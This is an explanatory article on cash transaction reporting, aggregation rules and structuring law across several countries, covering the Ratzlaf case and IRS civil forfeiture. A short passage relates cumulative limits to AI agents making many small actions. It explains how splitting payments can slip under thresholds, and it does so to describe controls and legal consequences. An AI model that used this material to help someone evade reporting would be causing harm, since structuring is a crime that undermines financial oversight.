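# Transaction structuring, aggregation rules and velocity limits in financial crime control, and their use for AI agents

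## Why large cash payments are reported and why splitting them matters

A bank in the United States must report to the federal government any transaction in which someone pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash. This requirement dates from 1970 and is part of the law against money laundering. A threshold is the amount at which a duty, a check or a block begins. People can avoid a fixed threshold by splitting the money into smaller sums, so legislators, bank supervisors and payment companies have responded with controls that apply to totals as well as to single payments.

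Money laundering is making criminal proceeds look like lawful money. A drug dealer can buy groceries with banknotes, but buying a house with them raises questions. Paying from a bank account raises fewer if there is a plausible explanation for the money in it. The US rule on suspicious transactions, *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), describes the aim more exactly as hiding or disguising the ownership, nature, source, location or control of funds derived from illegal activities.

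Cash is subject to special reporting duties because, unlike a cheque or wire transfer, it leaves no record of payer and payee at the banks on both ends. A bank counter is often the first place where anyone can tie the money to a person, and until then the only account of its history is the holder's. For the same reason, the duty covers only the physical handover of notes and coin. Cheque deposits and electronic transfers do not count as transactions in currency, according to *General rule and definitions*, a guide to the regulation from the compliance publisher Wolters Kluwer, so a customer can deposit a $50,000 cheque without triggering the cash report.

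Congress created the reporting duty in the Currency and Foreign Transactions Reporting Act of 1970, the original form of the Bank Secrecy Act according to a guide by Nasdaq Verafin (2024), which sells compliance software. Despite its later name, the Act requires banks to disclose some of their customers' private information to the government. The Treasury writes the detailed rules, chiefly through the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which also receives the reports. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the Secretary of the Treasury formally determines that the reports have "a high degree of usefulness in criminal, tax, or regulatory investigations", but gives no figures to support this.

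### The two reports

eCFR's *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency* requires every financial institution other than a casino to file a currency transaction report (CTR) on each deposit, withdrawal, exchange or other payment in cash of more than $10,000. Casinos have a parallel rule. A deposit of exactly $10,000 does not trigger the duty. Only the amount matters, so above that threshold a car dealer's takings, an inheritance kept in a drawer and the proceeds of a robbery all require the same report.

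Before completing such a transaction, the bank must verify the name and address of the person at the counter. It must also record the identity, account number and taxpayer number of anyone on whose behalf that person is acting. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the clerk must record the details of the document used to verify identity and may not simply write "known customer" on the form. The bank then has 15 days to file the report with FinCEN and must keep a copy for five years, according to eCFR's *Filing of reports*. Tax officials and law enforcement agencies can consult the reports, according to the El Cronista article *Banks automatically report banking transactions that exceed this amount in cash*. A shop or other ordinary business that receives more than $10,000 in cash, in one transaction or several related ones, must also file a separate form with the Internal Revenue Service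 and FinCEN.

The reporting process is open. The threshold is public, the customer must show a driving licence or similar document, and banks can give customers FinCEN's *Notice to Customers*, a leaflet that explains why the bank is asking.

Filing a suspicious activity report (SAR) depends on judgement. A bank must file one when a completed or attempted transaction "involves or aggregates at least $5,000" and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect one of three things. The first is that the money comes from illegal activity or that the transaction is meant to disguise such money. The second is that someone designed the transaction to evade the requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act. The third, broader ground is that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for the customer, and the bank has looked at the facts and found no reasonable explanation. Because "reason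 to suspect" is enough, a bank cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody there suspected anything if the facts it had should have made somebody suspicious.

The $5,000 figure comes from FinCEN's rule for banks. A separate rule in the eCFR requires money services businesses, which include money transmitters, to report from $2,000. According to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, the minimums across the various rules for banks range from zero for wrongdoing by a bank's own insiders to $25,000 in some cases where the bank cannot identify a suspect.

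A bank files a SAR with FinCEN, as it does a CTR. It has 30 calendar days to file after it first detects facts that may call for a SAR. If it has no suspect by then, it may take up to 30 more days to identify one, but it must file within 60 days of first detecting those facts. In urgent cases, such as an ongoing laundering scheme, it must also phone law enforcement immediately.

The customer must not learn that the bank has filed a suspicious activity report (SAR). No director, employee or agent of the bank may disclose a SAR or any information that would reveal that one exists, and a bank that receives a subpoena for one must refuse and tell FinCEN. The law protects the bank from liability to the people it reports. According to *Regulators Clarify*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, secrecy keeps the subject of a report from destroying evidence, moving the money or fleeing, and disclosure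 could also make banks reluctant to file.

FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued on 2 September with four federal banking supervisors, clarifies that banks must keep the existence of a suspicious activity report (SAR) secret, but not the transactions that led to it. A bank may ask a customer where money came from, or tell him that it has restricted his account over suspected fraud, even though a well-informed customer might guess from the conversation that a SAR exists. Morrison Foerster stresses that the statement changes no legal requirement.

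Currency transaction reports (CTRs) and suspicious activity reports (SARs) are designed to overlap. FFIEC's *Reports of transactions in currency*, an older text of the cash rule that has since been renumbered, exempts banks from filing CTRs on certain customers, including other banks, government bodies, listed companies and some established businesses that often handle large amounts of cash. (The FFIEC is the council through which US bank supervisors agree common examination standards.) The exemption does not apply to SARs, so if an exempt customer's yearly cash total rises sharply, the bank may have to report the rise as suspicious even though it does not have to file a CTR for any single deposit.

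An amount alone does not make a transaction suspicious, as FinCEN and the banking supervisors said in answers to frequently asked questions in October 2025. *Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Ballard Spahr, reports that a bank need not file a SAR merely because a cash transaction is close to $10,000. The bank must also know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer meant to evade the reporting rules.

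### A duty to report is not a block

Neither report stops a payment. FinCEN tells customers in a leaflet that there is "no general prohibition against handling large amounts of currency". Someone who sells a truck for $15,000 in cash can deposit all of it. The bank checks an identity document, takes the money and has up to 15 days to file its report. It can have longer to file a SAR, and the SAR rule does not require it to refuse the transaction. A bank may delay a payment or close an account for its own reasons, but that decision is separate from the filing.

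A blocking limit stops a payment at the moment someone tries to make it. For example, a cash machine will pay out only a set sum per day on one card, whatever the customer's reason for wanting more. If the $10,000 threshold worked this way, the seller of the truck could not deposit his money.

Reporting payments and blocking them have different drawbacks. A needless report takes a few minutes of an honest customer's time, intrudes on their privacy a little, and gives the bank some clerical work, so a legislature can impose the duty on everyone without first asking who is a criminal. But a report has no effect until an investigator reads it, and by then the money may be abroad. A block prevents the harm without an investigator, but it also stops some honest payments. Reporting therefore suits cases where the authorities can still punish the offender or recover the loss afterwards. Where they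 can do neither, it is much better to refuse the payment than to record it two weeks later.

Reporting and blocking are not entirely separate. The bank must verify identity before it concludes a reportable cash transaction, so the reporting duty blocks the payment only when the person refuses to show a document.

### Why single transactions are the wrong thing to test

Suppose a man has $12,000 in cash and a bank applies the $10,000 threshold to each deposit separately. If he deposits it all at once, the bank files a CTR. If he makes three deposits of $4,000 on the same day, each is below the threshold, so the bank receives the same $12,000 without filing a report.

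Lowering the threshold does not fix this. With a $3,000 threshold, each of his three deposits would trigger a report, but five deposits of $2,400 would not. In general, if the rule tests each deposit separately against a threshold T, a customer who makes n deposits can move up to n × T unreported. Moving more money takes more trips to the bank, but the rule does not limit the total. A rule that blocks payments based on their individual size has the same defect, since refusing every payment above $10,000 would not have stopped the three deposits either.

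Banks can detect split transactions by adding them together, which is called aggregation, and comparing the total with the threshold. For the CTR, US rules treat cash transactions on one business day as a single transaction if the bank knows they are by or for the same person. If the man makes all three deposits on one day, they total $12,000, which is above the $10,000 threshold, so the bank files a report. Spreading them over three days keeps each day's total below the threshold, but splitting cash to evade the report is a crime called structuring, even if the money was obtained legally.

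An AI agent (an AI system that takes actions through tools) raises the same problem when it can make many payments, send many messages or alter many records, each too minor for anyone to check. A control that tests one action at a time will pass them all, although the principal (the person or organisation the agent acts for) might not have approved the total.

### The five parts of a cumulative limit

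A cumulative limit applies to a total over a period, while an ordinary limit applies to a single transaction. The designer of a cumulative limit has to decide what it counts, whose activity it adds together, what period it covers, what total triggers it, and what happens then. Changing any of these can let the $12,000 through.

The CTR covers only physical cash. If one of the man's three deposits is a cheque, his cash total is $8,000 and the bank does not have to file one. Many kinds of cash transaction count. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, from the manual that US bank examiners use, lists deposits, withdrawals, cash machine transactions, loan repayments, exchanges of small notes for large ones and wire transfers bought with cash. The SAR rule is broader and covers "funds or other assets" of any kind. A designer may also count transactions, which makes sense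 where each one carries a risk regardless of its size.

Someone also has to decide whose transactions to add together. Three $4,000 deposits by three friends look unrelated if the bank totals deposits by the person at the counter, and deposits into three different accounts look unrelated if it totals them by account. The CTR rule can catch both because it covers transactions "by or on behalf of any person", but only if the bank has knowledge of the connection. Of the five parts, this is the hardest to settle with a number in a rule, because it depends on facts about people that they may have reason to hide.

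The window is the period over which transactions are added together. A one-day window limits how fast money moves but not the eventual total, because the count restarts each day. A longer window partly closes this gap but also catches more ordinary business. A café that banks $2,500 in takings every day never comes near $10,000 in a day, but passes it within a five-day week. The bank SAR rule sets no period for reaching its $5,000 threshold. It doesn't need one because the bank must also have grounds for suspicion, which allow it to distinguish the café from the man with $12,000 when the total alone would not.

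Raising the reporting threshold reduces the number of reports but misses more transactions. CTRs cover cash transactions of more than $10,000. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that his department was working on higher thresholds, PYMNTS reported.

The last part of a control is the consequence. Reporting and blocking matter most in financial law, but a control can also delay a payment, require a second approval or pass the case to a human reviewer. The choice of consequence affects the other four parts. A bank can report the café every week, but it would lose the customer if it refused the café's deposits that often. A block on the same total would therefore need to start at a higher amount, or use a total fitted to that business.

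Making one part of a reporting rule stricter does not reliably make up for a gap in another. If a bank lowers its reporting threshold from $10,000 to $5,000 but totals each account separately, it still has nothing to report when a customer pays $4,000 in cash into each of three accounts.

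## How separate transactions are added together

Section 1010.313 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out which cash transactions a US bank must treat as one when it decides whether to file a CTR. Totaling the cash in each account separately is not enough. Most of the difficulty is in interpreting the words "has knowledge" in the section.

### The US rule step by step

eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* treats all of a financial institution's domestic branches as one institution. A customer who pays $6,000 in cash into a bank's Dallas branch and $5,000 into its Houston branch on the same day has therefore paid $11,000 to one institution. The institution also includes any facility that holds the domestic branches' transaction records, even if it is abroad. Cash paid into the bank's foreign branches or into another bank does not count toward the total.

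The bank keeps two totals for each person, one for cash coming in and one for cash going out. If a customer deposits $6,000 in the morning and withdraws $6,000 in the afternoon, the bank files no report, because neither total exceeds $10,000 even though the transactions add up to $12,000. The bank also may not subtract one total from the other. A customer who deposits $12,000 and withdraws $5,000 has still paid in more than $10,000, although the net deposit is only $7,000.

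Both totals cover one business day (at the US Postal Service, any one day) and then start again from zero. A bank treats deposits made at night, over a weekend or on a holiday as received on the next business day. The regulation doesn't do this for withdrawals. Suppose a restaurant puts $4,000 in the night safe on Saturday and $4,000 on Sunday, then deposits $3,000 at the counter on Monday. All $11,000 counts as Monday's cash, and the bank files a report. One business day's total can therefore include cash from several calendar days. This mainly affects businesses with busy weekends, most of which have an ordinary reason for depositing cash.

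Under the words "by or on behalf of any person", transactions count toward one total if the same person conducts them or if they are conducted for the same person. A bookkeeper who deposits $6,000 for each of two unrelated clients has conducted $12,000 of transactions. Two employees who each deposit $6,000 for the same employer have conducted $12,000 of transactions on behalf of one person. FinCEN applies the same two tests to companies with a common owner, where it is harder to say who the person is.

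### What counts as knowledge

None of these steps leads to a report unless the bank knows that the transactions belong together. FinCEN's *How should a financial institution complete a CTR* (1992), whose form numbers are outdated but whose definition is still useful, counts what a partner, director, officer or employee knows, as well as information held in "any existing automated or manual system" that permits the institution to aggregate transactions. A bank whose software can total a customer's deposits across branches can therefore know the total even if no employee does, and failing to look at it is a poor excuse for not reporting.

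FinCEN gave several examples in the ruling. In one, a man deposits $7,000 in cash into his account, then returns to the same teller later that day and deposits $5,000 in cash into a different account. The teller realises that the deposits total more than $10,000 and fills in a CTR. In another, a teller pays a woman $4,000 from a joint savings account and later pays her husband $7,000. The teller must file a CTR naming them both.

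A bank may also learn of the transactions after the day they were made. For example, an internal auditor reads the previous day's cash report and finds five deposits to a department store's account, made at three offices and totalling $25,000. The store had an exemption, of a kind since replaced, for deposits of up to $17,000 a day. The bank must file, because the window limits when the transactions happen, not when the bank finds out about them.

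When a bank discovers late that several deposits add up to a reportable total, its report may lack some details. A teller who takes a deposit below the threshold has no reason to ask for the documents that a CTR requires. FinCEN expects the bank to make a reasonable effort to find the missing information and allows it to mark what it can't find as unavailable. In one of the ruling's cases, two of four deposits went into a night safe, so the bank may never learn who left them.

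The word "existing" leaves a gap in this definition. Under the ruling alone, a bank that cannot total cash across its branches would know less, and so report less, than a better equipped competitor. However, FFIEC's examination manual makes management responsible for systems or practices that aggregate cash transactions throughout the bank, so an examiner can object to poor systems without proving that the bank knew about any particular pair of deposits.

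Casinos have their own aggregation rule, section 1021.313. Under FindLaw's *§ 31.1021.313 Aggregation*, transactions are added together over a gaming day instead of a business day, and the regulation itself defines knowledge. The law deems a casino to know what its owners, officers and employees know through their work, including what they learn by examining its books, logs and computer records. An unread log therefore does not by itself give the casino knowledge, whereas a bank's existing system can do so under the 1992 definition.

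Money transmitters often take in and pay out cash through agents, typically local businesses acting in the transmitter's name. In FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2003), a customer gives one agent $7,000 in cash to wire to a named person. On the same day, he gives another agent of the same transmitter $7,000 for the same recipient. Neither agent knows of the other transaction, but the licensed transmitter knows of both. FinCEN ruled that the transmitter must file a currency transaction report, because a financial institution includes its agents as well as its branches, and because the transmitter knows the total.

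The customer asked nothing unusual of either agent, so neither could have seen the need for a report, however careful they were. That need was visible only in the company's central record. The report would still be required if he had named two recipients, because the cash coming in would still total $14,000. Cash paid out is counted separately, so if one recipient collects the whole $14,000 in cash from an agent, that agent must file its own report. FinCEN did not have to decide what would follow if the transmitter had never combined its agents' records. Under a test of actual knowledge, the transmitter might then have had no duty to file a CTR.

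### Other legal designs

Canada aggregates transactions over 24 consecutive hours instead of the bank's business day. According to draft guidance from FINTRAC (2023), the Canadian counterpart of FinCEN, a business must aggregate transactions that total $10,000 or more within that period and have the same conductor, beneficiary or third party on whose behalf someone is acting. The rule applies separately to cash, virtual currency, electronic transfers and casino payouts, so $6,000 in cash and a $6,000 transfer are not added together. Two cash payments of exactly $5,000 trigger the rule, though they would not in the United States.

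The regulation published by Justice Canada treats some separate transactions as one, under the heading "Transactions That Are Deemed To Be Single". According to the legal commentary *24-Hour Rule*, this applies only if the business, or one of its employees or senior officers, actually knows that the same person or entity is behind the transactions. Without that knowledge, they stay separate, however close together they are.

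US shops and other ordinary businesses report cash payments on a separate form, Form 8300. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 8300* (2023) treat any transactions between a payer, or the payer's agent, and the recipient within 24 hours as related. Transactions further apart are also related if the recipient "knows, or has reason to know" that each belongs to a connected series. The business adds up related payments over a period of up to 12 months and must file within 15 days of the payment that takes the total above $10,000. It then starts a new total for later payments in the series.

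A business does not have to ask whether a payer's cash transactions are connected if they fall within 24 hours. In IRS's *Form 8300 questions* (2010), which concerns a man who pays cash to an insurance company, the tax agency's lawyers wrote that the recipient's knowledge of a connection "does not come into play" within that period. The business still has to know that it is dealing with the same payer. Each branch of a business such as a retail chain counts as a separate recipient unless that branch, or a central office linking the branches, knows or has reason to know who is paying cash at the others. A bank's domestic branches, by contrast, automatically count as one institution.

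A dealer who takes cash instalments on a truck more than 24 hours apart can hardly deny having reason to know that the payments are connected. The Tax Adviser, a professional journal, describes related payments as those arising from the same underlying event. Consistent with this, a court clerk adds together several cash payments towards one bail requirement but need not combine payments towards separate requirements.

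Under British and EU rules, when linked transactions together reach the threshold, a business must carry out customer due diligence, which means checking who the customer is, rather than file a report. These totals matter mainly for occasional customers, because a business must check anyone with whom it forms a lasting relationship, such as an account holder, whatever the amount.

The thresholds in the UK's regulations, *The Money Laundering, Terrorist Financing and Transfer of Funds* (2017), apply to a transaction whether it is carried out in one operation or in several "which appear to be linked". Since 30 June 2026 the threshold has been £10,000 in cash for a high value dealer, a trader in goods who accepts large cash payments. For most other businesses it is £12,000, and for casinos £2,000. The regulations do not specify how far apart two operations can be and still appear to be linked.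 If a customer pays notes into a dealer's bank account, this still counts as a cash transaction, so the dealer cannot avoid the cash threshold this way.

HMRC, the tax authority that supervises these dealers, explains to its inspectors which payments count as linked in *When customer due diligence is required*. Cash instalments on one invoice are linked however long they take, and inspectors have seen instalments as small as £20. Several invoices paid with one bundle of cash are also linked, as are purchases that a dealer bills separately but sells on the same day or delivers together. HMRC's sector guidance for money service businesses suggests a rolling window of 90 days or three months, but the inspectors' manual warns that this is not appropriate for dealers in goods or art. An invoice links payments regardless of when they are made, but a currency exchange usually can't rely on invoices.

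The word "appear" gives a business only limited leeway to miss linked payments, because inspectors check the records for them. When inspectors find some that the business missed, they ask whether it had enough information to notice them and whether it deliberately ignored them.

In the European Union, Regulation (EU) 2024/1624 will apply from 10 July 2027, or two years later for football agents and professional football clubs. It defines linked transactions by the similarity of their origin, destination and purpose, or by "other relevant characteristics", over "a specific period". It does not specify the length of that period, and the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) has to supply the detail.

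AMLA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on criteria for business relationships* (2026) list signs that transactions are linked, which a business must consider. The customers may be relatives or business partners, act together, or use the same device or internet address. Most businesses would look for linked transactions within a "short timeframe" suited to their trade, while currency exchange offices, money remitters and some crypto services would use a rolling month. AMLA also proposes that those businesses treat three transactions in any 12 months as a sign of a business relationship, which would require due diligence however small the amounts.

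AMLA limits the work by asking businesses to use information that they have or should have. A crypto company already has its customers' internet addresses, and an exchange clerk can see two people come in together and confer, so neither would have to question customers solely to discover a link. Meeting one of AMLA's criteria does not prove that transactions are linked, and transactions may be linked without meeting any of them. AMLA's *Consultation on the draft RTS on criteria for identifying business relationships* (2026) has closed and its results will follow, so the details may change.

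Australia, by contrast, no longer adds separate cash transactions together for threshold reports. Its financial intelligence agency, AUSTRAC, used to let businesses decide whether several cash services to one customer made a single reportable transaction. AUSTRAC (2022) told them that from 1 July 2022 each transaction would be treated separately, and only one of A$10,000 or more would need a threshold report. AUSTRAC's *Reporting multiple cash transactions*, last updated in January 2024, includes two examples. In one, a woman brings A$14,000 in cash to a bank and asks the teller to put A$8,000 into one of her accounts and A$6,000 into another. In the other, a shopkeeper makes three deposits within nine minutes, A$12,000 in all, so that each matches one day's takings. The bank files no threshold report in either case.

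Australian banks must still watch for deliberate splitting. A bank that suspects it files a suspicious matter report. AUSTRAC's *Reporting structuring* requires the bank to have reasonable grounds to suspect that avoiding the reporting rules was the "sole or dominant purpose". If the shopkeeper's explanation fits what the bank knows of her business, the bank would probably not file a report of any kind. A US bank with the same facts would file a CTR without considering her reasons.

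### One set of payments under six rules

This invented example shows how much the total depends on the design of the aggregation rule. Dana and her brother Leo make six cash payments from Monday to Wednesday, all during normal business hours, using money that belongs to their mother, Ruth. Amounts are in local currency.

| Payment | Time | Payer | Branch | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| 1 | Monday, 10:00 | Dana | A | 4,000 |
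| 2 | Monday, 15:00 | Dana | A | 3,500 |
| 3 | Tuesday, 09:00 | Dana | A | 4,500 |
| 4 | Tuesday, 14:00 | Dana | A | 3,000 |
| 5 | Wednesday, 10:00 | Dana | A | 6,000 |
| 6 | Wednesday, 10:30 | Leo | B | 5,000 |

The six payments total 26,000, of which Dana hands over 21,000. At a bank, Dana and Leo each pay into an account in their own name. At a dealer, Dana pays for a boat on one invoice and Leo pays for a trailer on another. At a currency exchange office, they buy foreign money. In every case the recipient knows Dana's and Leo's names but may or may not know that the cash is Ruth's.

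| Rule | Recipient | Ruth's role unknown | Ruth's role known |
|---|---|---|---|
| US CTR | Bank | No report | Report on Wednesday's 11,000 |
| Canada, 24 hours | Bank | Report on payments 1 to 3 (12,000) | Reports on payments 1 to 3 (12,000) and 4 to 6 (14,000) |
| US Form 8300 | Dealer | Report after payment 3 (12,000) | A further report after payment 6 (14,000 more) |
| UK linked operations | High value dealer | Identity check by payment 3 at the latest | Same, with Leo's purchase in the total |
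| EU linked transactions, with AMLA's draft criteria | Currency exchange office | Identity check; Dana's total passes 10,000 at payment 3 | Same, with Leo's payment in the total |
| Australian threshold report | Bank | No report | No report |

The US bank's totals for Dana are 7,500 on Monday, 7,500 on Tuesday and 6,000 on Wednesday. The bank has nothing to report unless it knows about Ruth. If it does, it adds Leo's 5,000 to Dana's 6,000 on Wednesday, and the total of 11,000 is above the threshold. Monday and Tuesday stay below the threshold either way.

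Canada's rule catches the first three payments because they fall within 23 hours, but this depends on when the 24-hour window starts. A bank that ran the window from midnight to midnight would get the same result as the US bank.

The Form 8300 rules cover the same three payments with no need to show that they are connected. The shared invoice gives the dealer reason to know that Dana's later payments belong to the series, but these total only 9,000 and do not require another form. Adding Leo's payment would require one, but it counts only if the dealer knows or has reason to know that he and Dana are both paying for Ruth.

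Linking matters less to the EU result than the table suggests, because Dana's first payment alone exceeds the €3,000 threshold for occasional cash transactions, which AMLA lists among the regulation's lower thresholds. The same regulation introduces a ban on cash payments above €10,000 in business dealings, with an exemption for deposits at banks, so a European boat dealer would face a stricter limit. AMLA's criteria for linked transactions do not apply to that ban.

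In Australia, every payment is below A$10,000, so no threshold report is required. Knowing about Ruth matters only if it gives the bank grounds for suspicion. Suspicion can also lead to a report under the other countries' rules, but the table omits those reports.

### Certainty and coverage

A fixed window makes the rule easy to apply. Once a bank knows who is paying, its software can add up a day's cash, and the bank doesn't need to know why the customer came twice. Two banks with the same records get the same answer, and an examiner can check it by repeating the sum. A small shop can do the sum too, which matters because the duty applies to every car dealer and jeweller in the country.

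The CTR rule does not add together payments made on different days. If Dana pays in 15,000 within 28 hours on Monday and Tuesday, the rule counts each day separately, even if the bank knows exactly what she is doing. The rule also combines unrelated payments made on the same day, such as a customer's birthday money and the proceeds from selling a used car, but this mistake is tolerable when the result is a report.

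Rules based on a connection can cover a purchase paid for in £20 notes over a year without counting unrelated payments. But their coverage depends on what a business notices. The same six payments can require a report from a bank with good software but not from one with poor software. Where the test is actual knowledge, a business that invests in finding connections also creates more reporting duties for itself. "Reason to know" and AMLA's "should have" weaken the incentive not to look, because the duty still applies if a business ignores information it already had. However, these tests lead to disputes afterwards about what the business should have noticed.

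Banks dislike that argument. In its *EBF feedback on the AMLA Draft Regulatory Technical Standard on business relationships* (2026), the European Banking Federation complains of "significant legal and operational uncertainty" and asks for criteria that indicate risk without automatically triggering duties. Not every business agrees, and Global Digital Finance's *GDF Response to AMLA Consultation Paper on Draft Regulatory Technical Standards* broadly supports the aim of a balanced, principles-based framework. The cost of the uncertainty is hard to judge from either response. AMLA had no figures, so it based its own assessment of costs and benefits on professional judgement.

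Rules with fixed time windows still depend on recognising the payer. The US bank rule adds payments together only if they fall on the same day and the bank knows they involve the same person. Form 8300 adds a payer's payments together if they fall within 24 hours or if the business knew or should have known they were connected. This approach is better because the 24-hour test settles the easy cases by arithmetic, and the business needs to use judgement only for payments further apart. Only Australia's threshold rule avoids the need to recognise the payer, because it never adds transactions together.

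## Deliberate splitting as a crime in the United States

Dana's deposits of $7,500 on Monday and $7,500 on Tuesday require no CTR, but she commits a federal crime if she split the money to avoid the report. A shopkeeper who makes the same two deposits because those were the day's takings commits no crime. Because the crime depends on purpose, the law can cover splitting over any number of days without criminalizing the shopkeeper's deposits, but bank records do not show why someone made a deposit. For several years the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized money based on those records and usually asked the owners for their reasons afterwards.

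### What the law forbids and what prosecutors must prove

Section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, forbids three acts when done to evade the cash reporting rules. A customer may not cause a bank not to file a required report, for instance by persuading a teller to skip it. He may not cause the bank to file a report with a material omission or false statement. He also may not structure a transaction or help someone else to do so. Only the structuring ban applies to a customer who deposits $4,000 on each of three days, because the bank never had to file a report. Parallel provisions cover cash payments to shops and other ordinary businesses, and cash carried into or out of the country.

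The statute does not define structuring. According to a bulletin from OTS, a former supervisor of savings institutions, the Treasury added a definition to its regulations after financial institutions raised concerns about the lack of one. FFIEC tells bank examiners that a person structures if they conduct or attempt one or more cash transactions, alone or with others, to evade a currency transaction report (CTR). The amounts, the number of banks and the number of days do not matter, and the total need not exceed $10,000 at any one bank on any one day.

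The crime therefore covers much more than the reporting rule does. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting Structuring* gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 in cash on several different days to keep the bank from filing a CTR. This is structuring even though the bank has no CTR to file, and the bank should report the deposits as suspicious if they reach the SAR threshold.

Prosecutors must prove that the person split the transactions, knew that banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and intended to evade that report. They do not have to prove that the person knew splitting was illegal or that the money came from a crime. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the IRS, describes these requirements.

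Prosecutors usually have to prove intent through the customer's conduct. For example, a teller may remember that a customer took back some of his cash when the amount went over $10,000, which suggests that he knew about the report and wanted to avoid it.

A court can punish structuring with a fine, up to five years in prison, or both. The maximum prison term rises to ten years if the person structures transactions while breaking another federal law, or as part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

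### The loophole before 1986

For the first 16 years of cash reporting, no federal law specifically prohibited splitting. The Treasury could have required customers to file reports too, but it required only financial institutions to do so. Prosecutors therefore charged customers under general laws against concealing facts from a federal agency and against causing someone else to commit an offence.

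Justice Harry Blackmun described the mixed results in his dissent in the Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). One appeals court accepted such charges against a defendant who had bought about 21 cashier's cheques, worth some $185,200, under various names. (A bank draws a cashier's cheque on its own funds after the buyer pays for it.) Other courts threw out similar charges, some because the law did not forbid customers to split their cash.

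Congress created the separate offence in October 1986. A Senate committee explained its scope with the example of someone who turns $18,000 in cash into two $9,000 cashier's cheques, at different banks or on different days. He is liable if he does it to stop a bank from filing a CTR, but not if he does it for any other reason. Someone who splits $2,000 into four transactions of $500 is not liable either, because a bank would not have to report a single $2,000 transaction.

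### Ratzlaf's gambling debt

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a debt of $160,000 playing blackjack at a casino in Reno, Nevada. The casino gave him a week to pay, and he came back with $100,000 in cash. An official told him that the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000 but could take a cashier's cheque without a report. The casino then lent him a limousine and sent an employee with him to nearby banks.

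Ratzlaf learned that banks had to report large cash payments too, so he bought cheques for $9,500 each from different banks. At some banks, he and his wife each tried to buy one, but cancelled when they heard that buying both would require a report. He used the cheques to pay off $76,000 of the debt. The government never claimed that he had obtained the cash unlawfully.

The trial judge told the jury that prosecutors had to prove Ratzlaf knew of the banks' reporting duty and tried to evade it, but not that he knew splitting was illegal. The jury convicted him, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four.

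At the time of the case, the penalty clause applied to anyone "willfully violating" the reporting laws. Section 5324 already required a purpose of evading the report, so Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reasoned for the majority that "willfully" would be redundant unless it required something more. Lower courts had read the same clause as requiring a purpose to disobey the law when they applied it to neighbouring provisions. The majority held that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew structuring was unlawful.

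Ginsburg gave several examples to answer the government's argument that ordinary people do not split cash innocently. A small business owner might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. The government's lawyer had accepted at the hearing that such a person could be prosecuted. Others might split deposits because they fear that a report will attract burglars, or because they want to hide money from a former spouse. Ginsburg also recalled an 1862 stamp duty on cheques of $20 or more, which people could lawfully avoid by writing two cheques for $10.

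Blackmun thought the tax comparison failed. He wrote that lawful avoidance is an established part of a tax system with many thresholds, whereas evading a cash report deprives the government of all the information the report would have contained. He added that ignorance of the law is not normally a defence, and that anyone guilty of structuring already knows that the government regulates large cash transactions. He doubted that the business owner would be guilty if she had legitimate business reasons for frequent deposits. He also predicted that the new requirement would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible. Ginsburg replied that juries could infer knowledge of the law from a defendant's conduct.

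Blackmun was right about the cases already under way. According to *Structuring*, a page in the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, many had to be dismissed because agents had not collected evidence that the defendants knew structuring was illegal. Courts also applied the decision retroactively, and people with earlier convictions filed a large number of petitions. But Blackmun's word "impossible" was too strong. The department drafted a jury instruction for the new standard, and in 1995 a federal appeals court upheld structuring convictions under a similar instruction.

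By then Congress had reversed the rule for later offences. In September 1994, eight months after the decision, it gave section 5324 its own penalty clause, which omits the word "willfully". Prosecutors again had to prove only that the defendant's purpose was to evade the report. On the government's reading, Ginsburg's business owner would now commit a crime even if she had never heard of the ban. The Treasury had proposed that banks tell customers about the ban, but withdrew the proposal in 1989.

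### Seizing money without a prosecution

The government can also take structured money through civil forfeiture, a legal action against the property itself that requires no criminal charge against the owner. The 1986 law that authorised this had no "willfully" requirement, so *Ratzlaf* did not prevent these forfeitures.

An agent swears an affidavit that lists the suspicious transactions. If a judge finds probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that a crime may have occurred, he or she issues a warrant and the agents seize the money from the bank. The owner then receives a notice and can respond in two ways. He can petition for the return of some or all of the money without disputing that he structured it. The IRS then starts from a penalty of 10% of the structured amount and adjusts it for the circumstances. He can instead file a claim contesting the forfeiture. The government then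 has 90 days to bring the case to court, where it must show that structuring more likely than not took place. An owner who does not respond loses all the seized money.

These seizures were common and brought in money for the agencies involved. TIGTA counted 649 investigations in fiscal years 2012 to 2015 in which agents made civil seizures mainly for structuring. The agents seized $130.6 million, of which the owners had forfeited $57.5 million by September 2015. Other federal, state and local agencies that took part in an investigation could request a share of the proceeds, and had received approval for $25.3 million.

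Some federal prosecutors promoted what they called "quick hits", in which agents seized the money soon after they noticed the pattern, settled with the owner and moved on. Tracing money to drug dealing or fraud takes much longer.

*Seize First, Question Later* (Carpenter and Salzman, 2015) criticised the IRS for treating a series of cash deposits or withdrawals below $10,000 as enough evidence to take the money. The report was written for the Institute for Justice, which represents property owners against the government. By then the IRS had changed its policy. On 17 October 2014 it stopped pursuing the seizure and forfeiture of money "associated solely with 'legal source' structuring cases", unless exceptional circumstances justified it and a director of field operations approved. The New York Times published an investigation of the seizures eight days later. The number of investigations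 with civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in 2015, although it had already been declining.

### What the auditors found

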